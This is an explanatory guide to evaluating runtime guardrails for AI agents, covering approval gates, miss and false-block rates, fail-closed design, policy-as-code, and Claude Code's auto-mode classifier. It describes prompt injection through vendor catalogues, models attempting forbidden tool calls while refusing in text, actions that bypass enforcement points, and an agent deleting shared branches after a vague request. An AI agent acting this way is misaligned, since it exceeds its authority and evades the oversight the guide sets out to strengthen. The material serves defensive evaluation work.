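# How to evaluate runtime guardrails for AI systems: blocking, redaction, approval, alerts and audit evidence

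## What runtime guardrails do and how they fail

A runtime guardrail is a control outside an AI model that checks inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. It can block an action, remove sensitive data from it, hold it for a person's approval or raise an alert. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reserves the term for mechanisms that intervene during execution, which excludes policy documents and later audits. The term also excludes the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. In presenting its Agent Control Specification, an open standard for placing checks in agents, Microsoft notes that these instructions reach the model in the same stream as user input and retrieved documents. Other text in that stream can override them.

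An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. The model inside it produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to run a command, query a database, send a message or take some other action. The request gives the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, reads the request and executes it. An enforcement point is a place in the system where a guardrail can check the action and stop it before it takes effect. In its security guidance, the software company Red Hat says that the model may propose actions but only the runtime may authorise them.

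### Why a check on actions differs from a check on text

Many guardrails are text classifiers, models trained to recognise harmful content in a prompt or a reply. They assess the wrong thing when applied to actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that when such a classifier reads a command that would wipe a disk, its verdict depends on the words around the command and not on whether the command can be undone. Often the deciding fact is not in the text. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against formal rules, separates a well-formed call from a permitted one. For example, permission to issue a refund may depend on the state of the account, on a prior authorisation or on whether the agent has already tried the same refund, which the text of a second request may not show.

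Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models refused a request in their final reply but had attempted a forbidden tool call. They gave six leading models of early 2026 simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and sent them requests designed to extract protected data. Even when system prompts told the models to verify authorisation first, this happened in 219 runs, roughly one in twenty. With prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in text. A guardrail that checked only the final reply would have passed all of these runs.

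These figures count attempted calls to mock-up tools, so they do not measure harm done. They also may not hold for later models. When the experimenters turned on the guardrail's enforcement, the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but less personal data reached their replies.

### Five responses, four places

A guardrail can respond to an action in five ways. It can allow the action or block it. It can redact sensitive data, by removing or replacing it, and let the rest through. It can hold the action at an approval gate until an authorised person accepts or refuses it. It can also alert someone, though the action may go ahead before that person responds.

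Designers divide guardrail actions differently. Microsoft's specification has four verdicts (allow, warn, deny, escalate) and treats redaction as an effect that accompanies them. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test suite for agents and their guardrails, the guardrail can also return a call to the agent with an explanation of the fault. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, forwarding the full history. A product may offer only some of these actions. For agents in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, Microsoft lists only one action, annotating the risk and blocking, so a customer who needs an approval gate has to get it from another component.

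Foundry's guardrails can sit in four places, and most other schemes are variations on them. The first check examines the user's request before the model reads it. The second examines a tool call before the tool runs, the third examines the tool's result before it enters the model's context, and the fourth examines the final reply before it leaves the system. Microsoft's specification splits these further and adds checks at the agent's start and shutdown, for eight in all. Only the check before the tool runs can prevent the tool's effect on the outside world, but the check on the result can still keep personal data or planted instructions away from the model.

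An installed guardrail may not run at every step. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. In Foundry, an agent's own guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model, so tool calls go unscanned if a team configures the agent's guardrail without tool-call controls. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, skips output checks on replies it streams word by word, because those checks need the complete text.

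### One purchase, step by step

Koch's worked example is a company's purchasing agent, which searches supplier catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. Only approved suppliers may receive orders, and purchases above an illustrative threshold of EUR 5,000 need human approval. Suppose a warehouse manager asks such an agent to restock air filters.

The input check finds nothing wrong with the request and allows it. The agent calls a tool that fetches supplier files, and one file contains the supplier's bank details. The agent needs only the price and delivery date to compare quotes, so the check on the tool's result replaces the account number with a placeholder. The payment system keeps the real account number.

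The agent drafts an order to the supplier with the cheapest quote, but the company has barred that supplier. The harness passes the draft to the guardrail before the purchasing tool runs. The guardrail does not find the supplier's identifier on the approved list, so it blocks the order. Koch counts this check among the rules best suited to runtime enforcement because it needs no judgement about language. The agent can sometimes continue the task after a block. In a similar scenario in *Think Before You Act* (2026), the agent switches to the nearest verified supplier, and the system logs both the original intention and the correction.

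The new order goes to an approved supplier but comes to EUR 7,200, so the guardrail holds it. In the process OpenAI's guide describes, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a saved state. After a person approves or rejects the pending call, the same run resumes from that state, even if hours have passed. Here, the manager approves, the tool places the order, and a final check runs on the agent's confirmation before the manager receives it.

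A limit on single orders can miss a problem that spans many orders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with a limit of INR 50,000 per order. Text planted in a vendor's catalogue page steers the agent to a supplier whose prices are a fifth above the market, and it orders from that supplier forty times before the monthly review. Forty orders at the limit would commit INR 2 million without any of them needing approval. A guardrail can catch this only if it tracks orders, suppliers and prices over time and alerts a buyer when the pattern is unusual. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes monitoring for a comparable agent that can also lower the value the agent may commit on its own after a quarter of suspicious negotiations. In all these cases, including plain approvals, the guardrail also writes a decision record with the action,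 the policy version and the outcome.

### Measuring wrong decisions

To measure a guardrail's errors, an evaluator needs a set of actions that people have already labelled as dangerous or harmless. Three ratios follow.

- Miss rate = dangerous actions let through ÷ all dangerous actions
- False-block rate = harmless actions stopped ÷ all harmless actions
- Precision = dangerous actions stopped ÷ all actions stopped

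Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Unlike the miss rate and the false-block rate, precision depends on how common dangerous actions are. If a guardrail with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 3.8% checks 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous, it stops 9 dangerous actions and about 380 harmless ones, so its precision is 2.3%. On a test set where half the actions are dangerous, its precision would be 96%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the share of dangerous cases in the test set.

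The 3.8% comes from Cartagena and Teixeira, whose rules flagged 147 of 3,887 runs in which the user had asked only for permitted data. Under the same rules, the rate varied widely by model, from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which made more calls than its tasks required. In one flagged run, the user wanted to verify a single logging setting, and the model retrieved it and then requested the entire configuration. This is a false block if the evaluator labels the user's request, which was harmless, but a correct catch if the evaluator labels the agent's action, which exposed secrets. Labeling the action is better when evaluating a guardrail on actions.

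False blocks also add up when several guardrails run in sequence. Bhavsar, in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide on the website of the software vendor Splunk, calculates that five checks with 90% accuracy each would stop 41% of legitimate traffic. This figure (1 − 0.9⁵) assumes that each check wrongly blocks a tenth of harmless requests and that the checks err independently. If the checks tended to block the same harmless requests, the total would be lower. To meet Bhavsar's target of under 2% for the whole chain, five independent checks would each need a false-block rate of no more than about 0.4%.

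These formulas are poorly suited to holds for approval. A harmless order that waits ten minutes for a manager's signature takes up the manager's attention, even though the order hasn't failed. Koch therefore lists unnecessary escalations and added review work as burdens to measure separately.

### When the guardrail itself breaks

A guardrail is software, so it can crash, lose its network connection or respond too late. A guardrail that fails closed blocks the action until it works again, while one that fails open lets the action run unchecked. A working guardrail can also be set to default-deny, which means it refuses any tool call that no rule expressly permits. Security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, consider default-deny at the tool call the most important design pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system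 prompt is not a security control*.

Failing closed, or blocking actions when the guardrail itself fails, makes a system less available and sometimes less safe. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions whenever the checker raises an error or its information is stale. The exceptions are a few emergency actions, such as stopping all motion, which the operator can authorise in advance. The design also prevents a less noticeable failure, in which the checker crashes and the controller carries out the model's unchecked command.

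Proposals differ on how to choose between failing open and failing closed. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) bases the choice on the risk of the action. If the checker exceeds its time limit, high-risk actions stop and lower-risk ones may proceed with mandatory logging and escalation. Repeated failures switch the whole deployment to a reduced mode. Bhavsar bases the choice on the kind of failure, but the advice is contradictory. A safety guardrail that times out should fail closed, yet a guardrail that takes longer than 200 milliseconds should fail open with an alert, and a slow check on a payment can fall under both rules. Choosing by the risk of the action avoids this contradiction. It also agrees with OpenAI's advice for agents that do security work, which is to fail closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable. An evaluator can test the behaviour by switching the checker off during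 a trial run and counting the actions that still take effect.

### Why latency belongs in the evaluation

Guardrails operate under time limits, so their speed affects how much they protect. Bhavsar puts the tolerable delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a classifier that answers only "allow" or "block". Its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, against a target of 100. These times exclude the network and the surrounding application, so a user would wait longer.

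More elaborate checks take far longer. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared how much time different guardrails added to a whole task on simulated robots. Plain rule matching added practically nothing, single classifiers added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and a guardrail that used a language model to reason about every step added 22.81 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a purchase order but probably too long for a customer in a live chat. Bhavsar proposes running the fast checks first and using slower models only for what passes them.

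OpenAI's toolkit can also save time by running an input check in parallel with the agent. If the agent is only writing a text reply, the worst result may be some wasted computation. But if the agent uses a tool that places orders, an order may go out before the check finishes, so a check on such an action has to come first. Koch warns that people will find ways around safety controls that make a system unusable. A slow guardrail can therefore lose coverage, which is the share of executed actions that pass through an enforcement point.

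### Checked, correct, provable

Error rates describe only the actions that reach the guardrail. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) separately measured coverage, the share of actions that do reach it. The study replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through real agent software and compared the guardrails' own records with those of a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One set-up combined the harness's permission check with a gateway in front of the tools. These controls checked seven of the 15 actions, a coverage of 47%, and the other eight took effect unchecked. The actions were chosen to exercise different routes through the system, so this figure does not estimate coverage in everyday use. It does show that a guardrail with a low miss rate can still let many dangerous actions through. If dangerous actions reach the enforcement points as often as harmless ones do, the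 share of them that a guardrail stops is coverage × (1 − miss rate). With a coverage of 7/15 and a miss rate of 5%, that share is 44%.

In Toyoda and colleagues' results, "checked" means only that an action crossed an enforcement point. They do not claim to show whether the guardrail decided correctly, and a badly written policy may still have let the action through.

A third question is whether a guardrail's actions can be proved afterwards, since the guardrail writes its own decision records. The *guardscope* experiments treat each record as a claim to be checked. Before a measurement, the test software sends one action that the policy must deny, and it starts measuring only after the guardrail has refused the action and the matching record has appeared. A later denial counts as confirmed only if the kernel sensor shows no trace of the action. Few systems offer this kind of evidence. *From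 Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on traces, the linked records of the steps in an agent's run, and found little reporting of protection against later alteration. For the purchasing agent, a record that the guardrail blocked the barred supplier is stronger evidence once someone has checked the purchasing system and found no order.

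## From written policy to enforced rule

A policy is a written rule on what an agent may do, with an identifier, a version and an owner. Most policies are first written for people, in a form that software cannot enforce. Even "purchases above EUR 5,000 need approval" leaves open who may approve and whether the total includes tax. Someone has to turn the sentence into a condition on data that the guardrail can read before the action takes effect. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because a guardrail applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one, and no runtime check can recover a condition that the rule leaves out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which checks agents' actions against logical rules, treats writing a correct rule as a separate obligation.

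### Which requirements can become rules

Koch sets five requirements for the purchasing agent, including the list of approved suppliers and the illustrative EUR 5,000 threshold. Each requirement first has to fit a tuple of seven parts, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. For the threshold, the parts could be:

- a, who acts: the purchasing agent
- x, the type of action: creating a purchase order
- r, what the action affects: the company's money
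- φ, the condition: the total is above EUR 5,000 and no authorised person has approved the order
- δ, the decision: hold the order for approval
- ε, the evidence: a record of who approved what, and when
- o, the accountable owner: the finance department

A requirement is a good candidate for a runtime rule if software can detect the action before it happens, the rule is precise, stopping the action is tolerable, and a later review would come too late. The threshold meets all four conditions. The total is in the draft order, the rule compares two numbers, a hold only delays the order, and the order may bind the company once the supplier receives it.

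No one can turn the requirement that supplier ranking stay "fair, explainable, and contestable" into a condition precise enough for a program to test, because fairness here means weighing price against reliability, past service and the interests of new suppliers. Koch assigns this requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and people who review exceptions.

| Requirement | Koch's rating for runtime enforcement | Main controls | Evidence | Owner |
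|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | Restricted supplier directory; check before each order | Signed trace of the supplier lookup, decision and order | Procurement |
| Orders above EUR 5,000 need approval | High | Approval gate | Approval token, requester's identity, time, unalterable log | Finance |
| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials; authorisation of each tool | Permissions issued, access logs, denied actions | IT security |
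| Supplier ranking stays fair | Low | Ranking design, audits, human review | Audit reports, explanation template, register of exceptions | Procurement |
| Every change is attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging during the run; storage and replay afterwards | Full trace with actor, calls, arguments, results and decisions | IT operations |

Koch wants a named owner for every control but names one only for the approved-supplier rule, so the other owners in the table are examples.

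A company might enforce a measurable part of fairness, such as a minimum of three quotes per ranking. Koch's first evaluation criterion, policy fidelity, covers whether a control like this has narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic. A guardrail could block every ranking with fewer than three quotes while the agent kept favouring the same supplier. The guardrail's miss rate against the three-quote rule would be zero, but that rate would not measure fairness.

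Koch demonstrates the method on this one hypothetical case and has not tested it on a working agent. The paper's advice to give the agent only purchasing tools and limited credentials is still easy to accept, because the approved-supplier check is much simpler to enforce when the rule has fewer actions to cover.

### One rule in code

Companies can write such rules in a policy language, which a decision engine evaluates for each request, returning "allow" or "deny". Two common choices are Rego and Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source. In Cedar, the approval rule might look like this (an illustration, not tested code):

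```
@id("PUR-APPROVAL")
@version("3")
@owner("finance")
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing-agent",
  action == Action::"createPurchaseOrder",
  resource
)
when { context.totalEurCents > 500000 }
unless { context.approvalMatchesOrder };
```

The first three lines are labels. The `forbid` block names the agent and the action but leaves `resource` open, so it covers orders to any supplier. The last two lines give the condition, with the total in cents. The rule permits nothing by itself, so a separate rule must allow ordinary orders to approved suppliers.

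The labels do not affect the decision, but they identify the exact rule behind it in the decision record. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends logging the active policy version at every step, so that a reviewer can judge each decision by the rules in force at the time. Suppose the finance department lowers the threshold to EUR 3,000 in version 4. An order for EUR 4,000 that went through the week before was correctly allowed under version 3. If the record gives only the name PUR-APPROVAL, a reviewer could mistake that order for a miss.

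The identifier also matters during the run. The engine returns "deny" for a large order, but the company wants to hold the order rather than refuse it, so the surrounding software has to check which rule caused the denial. If only PUR-APPROVAL failed, the software holds the order for a manager. If the approved-supplier rule also failed, the software blocks the order, because a manager's signature should not override the supplier list.

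Both values in the condition must come from a source the model cannot write to. If the agent could set `approvalMatchesOrder` itself, it could bypass the rule. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design in which a separate control layer checks the model's intended action against the true state of the system. For a purchase, the harness would read the total from the draft order and compare the approval with the order's number, supplier and total.

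Evaluators can use a few test orders to check whether the rule matches the written policy. An order for exactly EUR 5,000 should pass without approval, because the policy requires approval only above that amount, and one for EUR 5,000.01 should wait. An order for EUR 7,200 should wait if the only approval belongs to an earlier order, or if the total has risen since the manager signed. Evaluators should also try an order with no total and one in dollars, which the written policy does not cover.

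Some researchers use language models to translate written policy into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a model to turn an agent's instructions, tool definitions and policy documents into Cedar. A conventional program then checks the syntax, looks for contradictions and compares the rules with a schema, a list of the actions and fields that exist. The program sends faulty rules back to the model until the set passes. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) does similar work for Rego. It finds the sentences that express access rules, extracts who may do what to which resource, generates the code, then compiles and tests it.

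Checks on syntax, schema and contradictions would still accept a rule with a threshold of EUR 50,000 when the policy's threshold is EUR 5,000, because the rule is well formed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* adds a check that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. This catches a forgotten requirement but would still pass a rule with the wrong number. A better defence is to have someone who has not seen the code write test orders from the policy sentence. If a test fails because the sentence is ambiguous, the sentence's owner has to decide what it means.

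Restrictions can also disappear after the translation. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), this can happen even when every component follows its own rules correctly. The paper calls the approved policy P, the credentials and rules that implement it M(P), and the effects those controls allow E(M(P)). A mapping α expresses these effects in the policy's own terms. The implementation preserves the policy's restrictions if

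α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of operations the policy permits. An implementation that allows less than the policy does costs useful work but breaks no restriction. One that allows more has granted authority that nobody approved. For example, PUR-APPROVAL covers the creation of orders. If a software update lets the purchasing tool change existing orders too, the set on the left grows while the rule and the policy stay the same. The description of what each tool can do therefore needs updating whenever the tool changes.

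### What a monitor can enforce

Koch's conditions for runtime rules draw on an older theory of what monitoring can achieve. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that check a program step by step and halt it if the next step would break a policy. The decision to halt can depend only on what the program has done and is about to do, not on what it will do later or might have done in a different run.

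Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. "No order above EUR 5,000 without prior approval" is a safety property because the run breaks the policy as soon as an unapproved order above that limit goes out.

"Every delivery is eventually paid for" does not qualify. At any moment before payment the agent might still pay, so there is no step at which the monitor should intervene, and halting the agent would only prevent the payment. Schneider makes the same point about a service provider. A monitor can stop a provider from doing anything else after a customer has paid, but it cannot make the provider deliver.

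Checking some policies requires comparing runs. Whether a message leaks a secret, for instance, depends on whether it would have been different if the secret had been different. Similarly, one common meaning of fairness is that a supplier's rank would stay the same if some irrelevant fact about the supplier changed. A monitor with access to only one ranking cannot check this, which is another reason to leave fairness to audits.

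Even some safety properties cannot be enforced. Schneider's example is a guarantee that nobody waits for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. Halting the program cannot ensure this, because time keeps passing after the program stops. For the same reason, no guardrail can ensure that a manager answers an approval request within an hour, although it can refuse the order once the hour has passed.

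*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gave the monitor more options. Besides halting a program, an edit automaton can suppress a single action or insert actions of its own. In the paper's example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes apples before paying, the automaton holds back that action until the matching payment arrives, then releases both together. If the customer does something else first, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the transaction. Approval gates similarly hold an action back for later release, and redaction replaces an action with an altered one.

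Ligatti and colleagues also supply two tests for any such mechanism. Soundness requires that everything the monitor lets through obeys the policy, and transparency requires that compliant behaviour keeps its meaning. A guardrail that blocks every order is sound but not transparent. If the evaluator labels actions by the written policy, a sound guardrail has a miss rate of zero and a transparent one has a false-block rate of zero. This may not hold if the evaluator labels actions by harm, because an order can obey the policy and still harm the company. Transparency also requires more than a false-block rate of zero, because a guardrail can violate it by changing the meaning of a compliant order without blocking it.

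For runs of finite length, a monitor called an edit automaton can enforce any property that a program can check on the sequence of actions. It holds back all actions until the sequence so far satisfies the property, and then releases them. Edit automata are a counterexample to a belief that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) describe as common among security researchers, that monitors can enforce only safety properties, whatever remedies they have.

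This strategy has limited use for agents because it assumes that the program can carry on while its actions wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that interactive programs often need the result of one action before they can choose the next. If lawful actions must go through immediately and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, despite its extra powers. For example, a purchasing agent can wait for a manager to release an order, but it cannot compare quotes while the guardrail is holding back the query that fetches them.

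### Rules that remember the run

A rule that checks each action separately can miss a forbidden sequence. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step is permitted, but together they may leak data. The same could happen if the purchasing agent read one supplier's confidential prices and then wrote to a competitor for a quote. A filter on the email's text might find a copied price list, but it would have no record of which files the agent had opened beforehand.

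Schneider's paper gives a simple example of a rule that depends on earlier actions, "no Send after FileRead". The monitor starts in a state in which the program may send messages. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which it rejects any attempt to send. It has to store only whether the program has read a file. Rules of this kind can still be safety properties, and Basin et al. (2012) name history-based access control as an example.

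Kaptein and colleagues generalise this into a function that the guardrail evaluates before each action:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path of steps it has completed, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a set of facts shared by all the company's agents. A rule returns the probability that the action breaks the policy, though most practical rules return only 0 or 1. An ordinary access list is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

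The guardrail does not have to reread the whole path each time. Kaptein and colleagues propose a short list of values that it updates after every step, such as the highest sensitivity level the agent has read. The purchasing agent's rules would need the following:

| Rule | What the guardrail must remember | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| No message to outsiders after reading confidential data | Highest sensitivity level read so far | One run |
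| Approval for orders above EUR 5,000 | Which order, supplier and total a person approved | Until the order goes out |
| A maximum number of steps | Number of steps taken | One run |
| No agent may handle two rival bids | Which agent has read which bid | All agents |
| A monthly spending limit per supplier | Running total for each supplier | All runs in the month |

A summary of a run can easily leave out details that an approval rule needs. Kaptein and colleagues define their approval rule as satisfied if an approval step appears anywhere earlier in the run, and they suggest storing this as a single yes-or-no value. Under that rule, a manager's approval of a EUR 7,200 order would also allow every later order in the same run, so the guardrail has to record what the manager approved.

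Rules that span several agents can fail because of timing. In the reference implementation from the software company Kyvvu, updates to the shared facts take a moment to reach every agent, so the guardrail may miss violations when many agents act at once. Suppose a supplier's monthly limit is EUR 20,000 and the company has spent 19,000. If two agents each place an order for EUR 900 at the same moment, both checks use the 19,000 figure, both orders are approved, and the total rises to 20,800. To prevent this, the guardrail has to reserve the amount before it approves an order.

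Rules that take a run's earlier steps into account can also produce many false blocks. A strict version of "no Send after FileRead" would stop the purchasing agent from requesting quotes once it had opened any file. Schneider notes that a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one it implies, but forbids some lawful runs. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a graduated rule instead, which divides the highest sensitivity level read so far by the maximum level. On a scale from 0 to 4, sending a message after reading level 3 data would score 0.75. The score depends on accurate sensitivity labels, so reading an unlabelled confidential file would not raise it.

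Scores from several rules combine as v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), which is the chance that the action breaks at least one rule if the risks are independent. With yes-or-no rules, one broken rule is enough to trigger a response. With graduated rules, small scores accumulate, so ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, and a guardrail might stop an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues concede that current scores express severity and that nobody has calibrated them against actual violations, so a threshold on v has no known miss rate. They recommend first running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have done, and comparing the results with a representative sample of past runs before enforcing them.

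Kaptein and Khan's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and both are affiliated with Kyvvu. To measure this type of rule, an evaluator needs whole runs as test cases, including lawful runs in which an agent reads confidential data and then has a good reason to write to someone outside.

### Where fixed rules are enough

Fixed rules always give the same answer for the same inputs. Kaptein and colleagues insist on this property because an auditor can then repeat a decision from the recorded inputs and check whether the guardrail followed its policy. Text planted in a supplier's catalogue cannot change how a fixed rule compares two numbers. Engineers can also check the rules for contradictions before deploying them.

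Such rules can also be fast. He and Yu tested their design on a prototype for managing cloud infrastructure, where it added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The policy rules blocked 93% of the unsafe actions in the benchmark. A second check, which tests whether a proposed action is consistent with the model's stated justification and with the situation it was shown, rejected the remaining 7%, which the policy rules alone would have let through. These figures come from the designers' own prototype and benchmark, so they do not predict how the rules would perform elsewhere.

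Fixed rules are not enough when the right action depends on what someone meant. If a manager asks the purchasing agent to "get the warehouse ready for winter", the agent might spend EUR 4,900 on heaters from an approved supplier. The order breaks no rule in the table of requirements, but the manager may have wanted only new door seals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes turning such open-ended goals into enforceable limits as one of the hardest problems in the field.

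The paper discusses several ways forward, none of which yet has formal guarantees. The system could propose limits in plain language, such as "door seals and insulation, up to EUR 2,000", for the manager to accept or narrow. The guardrail could then enforce those limits, but reviewing them takes the manager's time and attention. A company could instead prepare limits for common types of task, which are easier to verify but less flexible. A more distant possibility is a formal theory of how sentences map to permissions. The difficulty is that the limits must be simple enough for a manager to check and exact enough for software to apply.

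Where no such limits exist, a model-based classifier or a human reviewer has to judge the case, and each makes its own errors. Kaptein and colleagues' scheme treats a classifier's verdict or a person's approval as another step in the run, so a fixed rule can still require that step before a payment.

### Whether actions reach the rule

Every guarantee described so far assumes that actions pass through the check. He and Yu state this as a formal assumption of their design. Schneider requires that the monitor see every relevant step and that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor. Schneider also warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule's definition of "Send" must include them all. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to run its own code may act outside the layer that intercepts its calls.

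*guardscope*, the measurement by Toyoda and colleagues, tests this assumption. They built eight designs that differ in where the check sits. One has no check. Three place a gateway between the agent and its tools, with increasingly strict control of the surrounding traffic. Three place the check inside the agent software, one of them with a gateway as well, and the last places it in the operating system's kernel. The researchers ran the same 15 test actions through each design. Using the independent kernel sensor as the reference, they classed each action as checked, as bypassing the check, or as prevented by something other than the policy, such as a network filter.

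Together, harness permissions and a gateway checked only seven of the 15 actions, all of them tool calls. The permissions alone covered both types of tool call in the test, so the gateway added no coverage. But it gave the guardrail more to inspect, including the full content of the requests that passed through the gateway.

The kernel-level control also checked seven of the 15 actions, but a different seven. It missed every tool call, plus one action that fell into a documented gap in the product. If the two sets of results add up, a system with both controls would have checked 14 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but they did not test this combination.

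The combination would still not apply every rule to all 14 actions. A control in the kernel has access to file paths and network addresses, but not to which tool the agent called or with what arguments. PUR-APPROVAL depends on the order's total, so a kernel control could not enforce it. Evaluators should report coverage for each rule, counting only the enforcement points that receive the data the rule depends on.

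The test set is also narrow. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect, but the 15 test actions used only four of them. The results for the other 11 paths come from reasoning about the designs, and some depend on how a company connects its components. By that reasoning, actions on five of the 15 paths would get past every design except the one in the kernel.

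The software replayed prepared actions without a language model. This made the designs comparable, but it leaves open how often a working agent would take an unchecked path. The counts stayed the same when the researchers repeated the basic gateway test with a second agent harness, but the kernel-level control loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

Finally, a guardrail can check an action and still decide wrongly, so a version of PUR-APPROVAL with an incorrect threshold of EUR 50,000 would get the same coverage score as the correct version.

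## How Claude Code's classifier blocks risky actions

A fixed rule cannot determine whether a vague request covers a particular action. Coding agents often face this problem because developers who ask for a cleanup rarely list every file and branch the agent may delete. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but users accepted 93% of these prompts, and some turned them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, so it also applies to people who never chose it.

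### The path of a tool call

Many tool calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search, and calls that the user's settings permit. It also lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that checking routine edits would slow the work down, and that developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

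Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes outside the project folder. If a user had already given Claude Code blanket permission to run shell commands, the most damaging commands would skip this check. Auto mode therefore suspends the broadest permissions it recognises, though Anthropic concedes that any list of them will be incomplete.

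The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the post, and it works in two stages. In the fast stage, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs. If it does, the model reads the same material again in the reasoning stage and reasons through the case before giving the final verdict. Most calls pass the fast stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

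Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls because these can contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed more dangerous actions when it also received this material. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

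Because the classifier does not see tool results, it cannot check where the agent got some details. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding tool results protects against text planted in them. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them, but it only adds a warning to suspicious content.

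The classifier is instructed to first compare the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion, disabling logging and changing shared systems. It then checks for an exception, such as installing a software package that the project already lists, and finally considers what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. A company can edit the block rules, the exceptions and the list of trusted systems.

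In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the branches on their own machine.

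After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the restriction. For example, it might delete only the local branches. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If the agent is running without a user interface, Claude Code ends the process.

This limit is based on the number of blocks, regardless of their severity. It also allows repeated attempts. If an agent tries to reach the same dangerous result in three different ways, and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. In practice, the classifier would probably make similar decisions on similar attempts, which would lower this figure.

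Agents can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so any task would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It reviews the subagent's actions again at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

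### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of cases. The first set was harmless cases from 10,000 tool calls that its employees' agents had made in ordinary work. The second was 52 real dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data where it should not go.

| | False-block rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 real dangerous actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
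|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false blocks. It also let through about one in nine of the real dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. It never receives the actions that the fast stage missed, so adding it can only raise the miss rate.

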